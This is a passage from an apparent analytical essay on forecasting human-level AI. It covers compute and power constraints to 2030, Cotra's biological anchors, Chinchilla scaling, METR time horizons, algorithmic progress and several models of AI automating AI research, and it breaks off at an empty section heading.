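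The module's branch for a race between companies looks most like what has happened. SpaceX's plans also come close to the government-sized budget. Finance.ua reports that the company intends to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, or about 0.9% of US GDP. This is only a plan, and SpaceX has other customers for its computers, but in 2021 the team thought a budget this large would require something like the Apollo program.

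### What could slow growth before 2030

Epoch AI asked in 2024 how large a training run the world could support by 2030, and concluded that about 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely feasible. That is 10,000 times GPT-4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, it gets there in 2029. For each possible constraint, Epoch estimated the largest run it would allow:

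| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens (small pieces of text or other media) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the computer | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

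Epoch expected power to run short first. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's, which needed about 27 megawatts. Epoch assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic would double their efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama 3.1 needed, or 6 gigawatts.

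No single site is near 6 gigawatts yet. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, not counting cooling. A 6-gigawatt training run would need a much bigger site or several linked ones, and developers have so far demonstrated training across campuses only at smaller scales. Developers still have time to build, since the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction starts.

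Chips may be the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have expanded faster by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. If their use quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it after about three years and could then grow only as fast as the chip industry.

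AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Soto and colleagues describe this memory as a binding constraint as models scale. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. With few suppliers and fast-growing demand, heavy spending could easily push up the price of computation, but MTAIR's module leaves this effect out because the model has no feedback loops. Shortages already affect budgets. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because of late deliveries of outside capacity.

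The last row of the table comes from how training works. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the network's weights, and make the adjustment before the next step begins. The signal has to pass through the network's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, so a step has a minimum duration however many chips are used. Developers can use more chips by putting more data into each batch, but past a certain batch size, extra data adds little to what the network learns from a step. A larger model then needs more steps, one after another, and only a limited number fit into nine months.

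Moving data between chips starts to slow training runs well before that limit. On current hardware, a run larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP spends more time moving data than doing arithmetic, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch paper. Larger runs are still possible, but their utilisation falls, so the 40% in the worked example would be too optimistic for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

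Money is harder to predict. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 and about minus $45 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua, and the four big spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Alphabet and Meta are raising money by selling securities. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for 2026, but companies can keep spending more than they earn only as long as investors are willing to cover the difference. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that growth will continue to 2030 and lists a change in investor sentiment among the most likely reasons it might not. The MTAIR team may be right that budgets would recover from a cut, but the cut could still delay HLMI by as long as the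 recovery took.

### One price for every route

The module uses a single price for computation across all routes. The team knew that specialised hardware might favour some routes over others, but left this out because it seemed too complex to model. The omission matters more now that most of the money goes into chips designed for neural networks. These chips are fastest at multiplying large blocks of numbers at low precision. A brain simulation that updates each synapse only when a spike arrives would spend much of its time fetching scattered values from memory, and simulated evolution might need a detailed physical environment that runs poorly on these chips.

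Even within deep learning, FLOP/s can be a misleading measure. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. For emulation or simulated evolution, FLOP/s could overstate usable capacity, because a cluster like Colossus could run these programs at far less than the 40% of peak speed it might reach when training a language model.

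## How much training compute would scaled-up deep learning need?

By 2025 the largest training run with a public estimate had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI thought that 2 × 10^29 would be feasible by 2030. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of how much human-level AI would need.

"TAI" stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. The systems she had in mind resemble HLMI. They could take over a wide range of jobs, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering.

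### Six anchors and their weights

For each of her biological anchors, Cotra estimated how much compute training would take with 2020 algorithms if that anchor were the right guide. Each estimate was a probability distribution covering many orders of magnitude. She weighted each distribution by how likely she thought its anchor was to be right, then added them together.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
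|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation a brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
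| Evolution | Computation in all our ancestors' nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

(Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but the median she gives for it, about a year, fits a range that starts at 12 days.)

She chose the weights by judgement, starting with the anchor that needed the most compute. She was about 90% confident that the evolution anchor, or one needing less compute, would be enough, because machine learning had already matched some animal abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. She was 80% confident that the long-horizon network, or an anchor needing less compute, would be enough, though she could see how someone else might put the probability at a third.

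Cotra also lowered the probability of very small compute requirements. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 was for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. It used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounted values from there up to 10^27, with smaller discounts for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

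In the last step, Cotra projected algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending to calculate the chance that the necessary training run would be affordable by each year. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low. The blogger Scott Alexander gives her results in *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

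### The neural network anchor, step by step

The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight between them, and they share one formula:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of samples

A subjective second is what a model would experience in one second at a human pace, however fast it actually runs. Cotra's central figure was 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for engineers' designs being less efficient than nature's. She based this partly on comparisons between human technologies and their natural counterparts. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so it is weak evidence about the algorithms of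 2020 in particular. This matters because Cotra then subtracts algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards.

The number of samples needed depends on how many parameters the network has. Parameters are a network's adjustable values, roughly equivalent to synaptic weights. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. People speak about 2.5 words per second and react in about a quarter of a second, so Cotra thought a model working at human speed would need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which implies 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

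Larger networks need more data. Cotra's central estimate, which she fitted to existing results, was

samples = 1,700 × parameters^0.8

For 3 × 10^14 parameters, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or roughly two per parameter.

The effective horizon length is how much experience the learner needs before it can tell whether a change improved its performance. In effect, it sets how long each sample lasts. With a horizon of one second:

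10^16 × 1 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP

With a horizon of one year, which is about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds:

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^7 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

The first total is about 30 times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Changing only the horizon raises the total to about a billion times the compute of that run.

These central values don't reproduce Cotra's medians exactly. For 32 seconds, the midpoint of her short range, the formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 20 times her published median. The two need not agree, because she combined whole distributions instead of single values, but the gap shows how rough the numbers are.

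The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra assumed 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, along with a horizon of 1 to 32 years. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, not through the brains themselves. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network with so few parameters, because each one would have to take part in millions of operations per step. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how much an ordinary network has to learn over long horizons.

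She also had some evidence against the anchor. Suppose a network about a tenth as powerful as a mouse's brain could learn a new video game as fast as a person does, with a horizon of one hour. For an ordinary network with 3 × 10^9 parameters, the formula gives:

10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Cotra put the cost at $200 million in 2020, so unsurprisingly nobody had done it. If the genome set the number of samples, training the same skill would have cost only a few million dollars, but researchers had tried without much success to build systems that learn this way.

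### What Chinchilla changed

The exponent of 0.8 soon needed revising. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used more than 400 language models of different sizes to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. It found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The researchers tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla clearly outperformed both Gopher and GPT-3.

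As a rule of thumb, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. The ratio stays nearly constant as models grow because of the shape of the scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model could remove. A and B are constants. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the data grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this formula to derive the best ratio of training tokens to parameters. This ratio barely changes with compute because the exponents a and b are almost equal, at around 0.35. It can still depend on the data, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the result,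 cites work in which better data lowered the ratio.

So samples should grow in proportion to parameters, not to parameters^0.8 as in Cotra's law. In a discussion of what this means for her forecast (nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*), Jacob Hilton, a researcher who has studied scaling laws, said that a model 100,000 times larger than those of the time would need ten times more compute than she had estimated. With 20 samples per parameter, Cotra's brain-sized network would need 6 × 10^15 samples, about nine times as many as under her law.

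A direct calculation for a language model of that size is also possible. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token:

6 × 3 × 10^14 × 6 × 10^15 ≈ 10^31 FLOP

This equals Cotra's short-horizon median, though the match is partly a coincidence because a token isn't the same as a subjective second. Training would also take 6,000 trillion tokens, which is within Epoch AI's range for the world's supply by 2030 but well above the low end.

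Chinchilla showed developers how to get better models from the same compute, which should bring human-level AI closer, yet it pushed Cotra's forecast later. nostalgebraist explained that Cotra sets the parameter count from the brain, so her model forecasts when a network of that size can be trained, however good smaller ones become. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, suggested lowering the parameter count to compensate. Neither the Chinchilla update nor a lower parameter count would change her overall distribution much, because she had already allowed for a wide range of exponents, including 1 and above.

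### Why the horizon could be seconds or years

Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years. A transformative system would probably have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person. Cotra doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning procedure by hand, so they would have to train a model to develop its own, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done this with animals, and each comparison of two animals' learning ability took roughly a generation. This suggests a horizon of months or years.

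There are several ways around this. A teacher can reward a step now because it will help later, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning, chain many together to reach a good decision, and then learn to reach that decision directly. Some skills also carry over by themselves, so a model that learns the rules of addition from small sums may not need practice with enormous ones.

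Long-horizon skills may also be simple. Suppose a robot has to learn to control a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps to earn a reward. Most of the difficulty is in learning to walk, and each attempt at that gives feedback almost at once. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per attempt but should need few attempts, because it is so simple. If 999 out of every 1,000 samples last one step and the other lasts 10,000, the average is about 11 steps. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2. A match lasts about 20 minutes, but the program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, mostly because its fast combat skills made up for its mediocre strategy.

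The average is very sensitive to the mixture, though. If 1% of samples had to last a year, the effective horizon would be at least 3.65 days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of the data goes to one-second skills, the same share of what remains goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody has a way to measure that share, but lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and the training compute about 150,000-fold.

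### The lifetime anchor and the largest models

A childhood gives a much lower figure. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so for a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s:

10^15 × 5.7 × 10^8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The MTAIR team counted 18 years of brain computation. Cotra counted about 32, up to a person's most productive age, and got 10^24 FLOP. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, Grok 4 took almost 900 times as much computation to train as an 18-year childhood, and it still fell short of doing almost every job that people can. So with the methods of 2025, a childhood's worth of computation was nowhere near enough, unless the brain does far more than that. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, training Grok 4 took only about nine childhoods' worth.

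But children don't start from nothing. Evolution may have given newborns a sense of what faces look like, how objects move and how language is structured, while a neural network has to learn all of it from data. The MTAIR team therefore multiplied the childhood figure by a factor to account for this evolutionary "pre-training". Cotra multiplied hers by about 1,000, partly for the same reason, but also because existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and because artefacts tend to compare worse with nature in the resources needed to make them than in those needed to run them. She called the choice of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary.

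That adjustment brings the lifetime anchor to 10^27 FLOP, and training Grok 4 used half of that. Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so Grok 4's compute has to be adjusted upward for later improvements. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her forecast, cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms have made training about three times more efficient each year. Over five years that is a factor of about 240, so Grok 4's compute was equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times the lifetime anchor's final median and about a hundredth of the short-horizon network's.

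I would therefore count Grok 4 as evidence against the lower half of the lifetime distribution, but not as a refutation of the anchor.

Cotra's multiplier has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, which is too wide for any single training run to rule the multiplier out. On the MTAIR map, people who expect HLMI soon after computers match the brain would give most of their weight to this approach. The MTAIR team gives it more weight if neuroscience suggests that the brain's design is simple, since evolution would then have had less to build in.

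### Extrapolating from performance

The MTAIR team added an anchor that doesn't depend on biology. It plots the best deep learning systems' scores on standard benchmarks against the compute used to train them, and extends the trend to human level. This assumes that abilities deep learning lacked in 2021, such as abstract reasoning and understanding cause and effect, will emerge with scale quickly enough to keep the trend going. The anchor's weight in the model depends heavily on whether human-level scores on current benchmarks would amount to HLMI.

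Another difficulty is that a trend line through benchmark scores mixes the effect of compute with the effect of using it better. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. That was more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher, which used the same training compute.

Epoch AI's "direct approach" starts from the scaling law. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* explains it using a measure called k-performance, where a model has reached length k if a trained judge can't tell its output from a human's over that length. The gap between the model's loss and E, the error that no model could remove, is the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a human didn't write the text. If the gap shrinks to a tenth, the judge needs ten times as much text. A forecaster can pick a length that matters, such as that of a scientific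 paper, and calculate the compute needed to make the gap small enough for a model to reach it.

With both exponents at 0.35, shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size takes about 720 times the parameters and 720 times the data, which is about 500,000 times the compute. This calculation probably overstates the requirement, because a model can do good science without being indistinguishable from a scientist. For example, a judge might recognise its papers by a harmless habit of style. According to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, the approach also relies on scaling laws holding far outside the measured range, and works better as a theoretical framework than as a precise forecast.

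### Does training cost grow with task length?

In Cotra's formula, doubling the effective horizon doubles the training compute. If the effective horizon is also as long as the task, a system that can do month-long projects should take hundreds of times more compute to train than one that can do hour-long ones. The MTAIR team doubted this, using the example of writing a book. A 1,000-page book may take 100 times as long to write as a 10-page one, but someone who can write the short book probably has most of the skills for the long one, so learning to write the long one shouldn't take 100 times as long.

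Long books do make some extra demands, such as keeping the characters consistent over hundreds of pages, and a model gets less practice at this than at grammar. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, used a toy task based on images of handwritten digits to test how much more training a longer horizon requires. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and they varied how far ahead it took rewards into account. A longer horizon mostly multiplied the training needed by a constant and didn't change the exponent of the scaling law, as Cotra had assumed.

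However, the multiplier grew more slowly than the horizon. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* explains that the number of samples was the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part were 100 samples and each step of the horizon added one, going from 10 steps to 1,000 would raise the total from 110 to 1,100, so a horizon 100 times longer would need only 10 times as many samples. The experiment left out the rarity of rewards in long tasks, which could increase the number of samples needed.

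It's also unclear how far any such law extends. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found laws that extrapolated well when the researchers measured performance with a variant of the Elo ratings used in chess, but argues against scaling laws for arbitrary environments. Cotra's long-horizon estimate applies a scaling law to training episodes that last subjective years, a length nobody has tried.

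METR's measurements are the best evidence of how the length of tasks AI systems can complete has changed in practice. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February.

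In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The earlier estimates are also uncertain, since a correction in March cut those for recent models by up to 20%. A horizon measured at a 50% success rate on software tasks is also weak evidence of whether a system could be trusted with a different job of the same length.

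Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew about 60-fold, while public estimates suggest that training compute only tripled. If algorithms also improved threefold a year over the 2.4 years between the two releases, effective compute grew about 40-fold, roughly in proportion to the time horizon. Not all of the gain came from training, however. Around 2024, developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* links this to a faster rise in time horizons.

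The same essay argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds but are not yet human-level. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of tasks a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a system must wait for useful feedback during training. A model could learn from feedback every few seconds and still complete tasks that take hours. Testing the short-horizon anchor would require training a model with around 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms and seeing whether it was transformative.

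The dispute matters less for dates than a gap this large might suggest. Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3,000 times her short-horizon one. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander's review says she expected, covering that difference takes a little over six years. At 10.7-fold a year, which the review gives as the actual rate, it takes less than three and a half.

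## What must improve in deep learning besides scale, and how much of it can AI supply?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, better algorithms probably raised effective compute more than larger training runs did. So MTAIR's deep learning route also needs software progress, even though it assumes no fundamentally new ideas. Developers need algorithms that use less compute, and they need data or training environments that teach general skills.

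The MTAIR team extrapolated from the past rate of algorithmic improvement. In their model, this rate increases if developers race to build HLMI or if AI systems begin to help with the research.

The data condition depends on what the team called the hard paths hypothesis, the claim that few environments or datasets straightforwardly select for general intelligence. A program rewarded for winning one video game can do very well by learning that game's tricks, without learning skills that would help it elsewhere. If most environments are like this, a larger training run on the wrong data only produces a better specialist, and developers have to find or build the rare environments or datasets that do select for general intelligence. If the hypothesis is false, almost any large and varied dataset will do, and compute is the main thing missing.

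### How fast do algorithms improve?

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because it is whatever improvement remains after accounting for compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted scaling laws to hundreds of past language models and estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That averages 2.5-fold a year, though forecasters usually quote it as threefold.

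Later estimates differ more widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists one of 3.5-fold a year and another of tenfold, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026. Both cover everything developers do to improve a model, including training after the initial run on text. Over five years, a tenfold annual rate produces about 400 times the gain of a threefold rate. The uncertainty has grown since 2024 because developers stopped disclosing how much compute their models use.

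In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed one innovation at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well as before. On its own, each of most of the innovations made training less than twice as efficient. Together, they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other things the team didn't test raised the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

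Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM after 2017, and its advantage grows as training runs get larger. In the experiments, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the compute of 2023 and attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data multiplies that by 3.7, and smaller innovations bring the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

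The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. It also conflicts with Ho and colleagues, who found that innovations had a negligible effect on the exponents of the scaling law. But they used data from historical models, and compute grew steadily over the same years, so a gain that came from scale could easily look like one that came with time. The experiments separate the effects of scale and time, which makes them better evidence on this point even though their models were small.

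If Gundlach and colleagues are right, MTAIR's trends for hardware and algorithms are not independent. If a shortage of power or money stopped training runs from growing, algorithmic progress would slow too. Small developers would gain much less from new algorithms than large ones. The team estimates a total gain of only about 20-fold over the period at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

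The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Many recent transformers use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network runs on each token. The efficiency of successively larger models of this kind grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. A forecaster using an old baseline could therefore measure rapid progress even in years without any new inventions.

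### Can developers build the right data?

Until recently, the data condition was mainly about how much good text exists. Since around 2024, developers have put much more effort into reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a task with an automatic way to score attempts, such as a broken program with tests that a correct repair must pass. The model can practise for as long as the developer is willing to pay for compute.

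This weakens the argument from hard paths. Developers may rarely happen to find environments that select for general skills, but that matters less if people can build them on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues think developers may find it easier to produce more of such data than to keep improving their filtering of web text, which looks like a one-time gain. AI systems could also help design the environments.

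However, environments are easiest to build where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and games. Nobody has a quick test for whether a manager hired the right person or a founder chose the right market, and MTAIR's definition of HLMI includes both jobs. Developers could write thousands of environments for checkable work and still have few for the rest. Whether the data condition is met would then depend on how well skills carry over from checkable work to other work.

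Outsiders have little evidence on this because laboratories have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, and there are almost no estimates of what they spend on data. The early gains from reinforcement learning may also overstate the long-run rate of progress. Daniel Kokotajlo has suggested that progress sped up after 2024 because reinforcement learning started from a small share of training compute and grew quickly. Once it takes up most of a training run, it can grow only as fast as the whole run does.

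### What might scale never supply?

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who led AI research at Meta for years, thinks large language models are the wrong kind of system. A model that learns to predict text learns what people write about the world, but in his view it doesn't learn how the world behaves well enough to foresee the results of its own actions, and more text won't change that. He proposes networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict in abstract terms what will happen next, and that use these predictions to plan. Such networks would still be deep learning, so his objection to the current approach doesn't rule out deep learning as a route to human-level AI.

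Kokotajlo finds two other limits more plausible. Today's models don't keep learning on the job as an employee does, and they need far more data than a person to learn a skill. But he points out that deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years, and he sees ways around these two. A company could pool the experience of all its deployed copies, retrain often, and give each copy a huge store of notes to consult.

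He also argues that AI research may not require either ability. If so, systems much like today's could automate most of the research and then discover the missing ideas. This is a better reply than the appeal to past success, since it holds even if the critics are right about what is missing. But it could fail if AI systems are good only at improvements that are easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that such systems would remain weaker at finding the breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings.

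### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson built the first detailed model of this feedback. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asks how long it would take to go from AI that can automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. If AI can write any email but there are only enough chips to write a tenth of the world's emails, it can perform the task but not yet automate it.

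Davidson's central guess is that the 100% system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the 20% system, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Three quantities determine how fast developers cover this gap:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

As effective compute rises, AI can do more tasks, including some of the work of improving software and designing chips. Software and chips then improve faster, and the economy also grows faster, which pays for larger training runs. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap takes about 12 years without AI's contribution and 5 years with it.

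With inputs sampled at random from their plausible ranges, the median falls to 3 years, with an 80% range of about 0.8 to 12.5. One reason is that the gap can't be large if human-level AI needs little more compute than today's systems use. The model's median date for AI able to perform all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the date from Cotra's framework with the same training requirements.

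Some of the model's behaviour comes from convenient assumptions. The code calculates the compute needed for easy tasks from the requirement for full automation and the gap between that and the requirement for 20% automation. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP and 20% automation takes 10^32, the code sets 5% automation at about 4 × 10^30. If a user then raises the requirement for full automation 1,000-fold but keeps the 20% figure, the requirement for 5% automation falls about twelvefold. As a result, AI in the model starts to attract heavy investment about two and a half years sooner, even though the user changed only the estimate for the hardest tasks.

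Davidson also assumes that some quantity of compute would have been enough with 2020 algorithms, and he leaves out data and environments. His model therefore rests on a premise that LeCun disputes and that conflicts with the hard paths hypothesis. Epoch AI's GATE sets its training requirement in much the same way but models in more detail how AI's effect on the wider economy funds further AI. With its median settings, it projects full automation in 2034.

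### The AI Futures Model

By late 2025 forecasters could work from measurements of real systems. That December, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published the AI Futures Model, which estimates the compute requirement by extending the trend in METR's time horizons instead of comparing AI with the brain. Its other inputs include the leading project's computing power, the size of its research staff, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

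The model has three stages:

- In the first, AI takes over programming, until it can replace a leading project's entire coding staff.
- In the second, AI acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher.
- In the third, AI does all the research, and the model estimates how quickly it would reach superintelligence or whether progress would fizzle out first.

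Taste matters so much in this model because automated programmers soon run short of computing power for their experiments, and better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves but coding and compute do not, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for full automation of coding was late 2030. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. Kokotajlo forecast full automation of coding in 2030 and AI matching the best researchers in 2031. Their previous model had given dates three to five years earlier for a similar milestone. Most of the change came from modeling more carefully how much partly automated research would help, rather than from new evidence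 about AI.

The dates also depend heavily on whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, this input alone could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo calculated that a purely exponential trend would delay his result by five years, to 2034, but would give 2030 if horizons doubled every four months. The forecasters' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

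### METR's simpler version

Thomas Kwa wrote METR's model in February 2026 to see how much of this complexity was necessary. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. Its first equation gives the speed at which software improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of increase, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of these gets twice as much human labour when AI does half of all tasks, and 100 times as much when it does 99%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, while β sets how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

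The second equation determines the automated fraction:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that. AI never automates everything in this model, an assumption Kwa chose to be cautious.

The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and by 2035 most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start. Two parameters affect the date far more than the others. One is v, which determines how much more effective compute it takes to go from 50% to 99% automation. It takes about 1,000 times more at one end of Kwa's range for v and 240 million times more at the other. In the model, effective compute grows 13-fold a year as of January 2026, 2.6-fold from hardware and fivefold from software. At that rate,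 going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 years at one end of the range and 7.5 years at the other.

The other is β. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same percentage improvement takes twice as much research as before if β is 0.3, and ten times as much if β is 1. Kwa found that either a high β or slow automation could delay the median to around 2034 or 2035, but only both together would push it past 2036.

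Automation contributes less to the result than the title suggests. With α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, both inside Kwa's ranges, raising automation from 50% to 99% makes research 2.2 times faster, whereas ten times as much compute makes it 5 times faster. METR's forecast for 2032 therefore depends largely on continued improvements in compute and algorithms, and much less on runaway self-improvement.

Kwa admits his parameter values are educated guesses. He would like to test the model against earlier years but doubts this is feasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

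### What the evidence from 2026 shows

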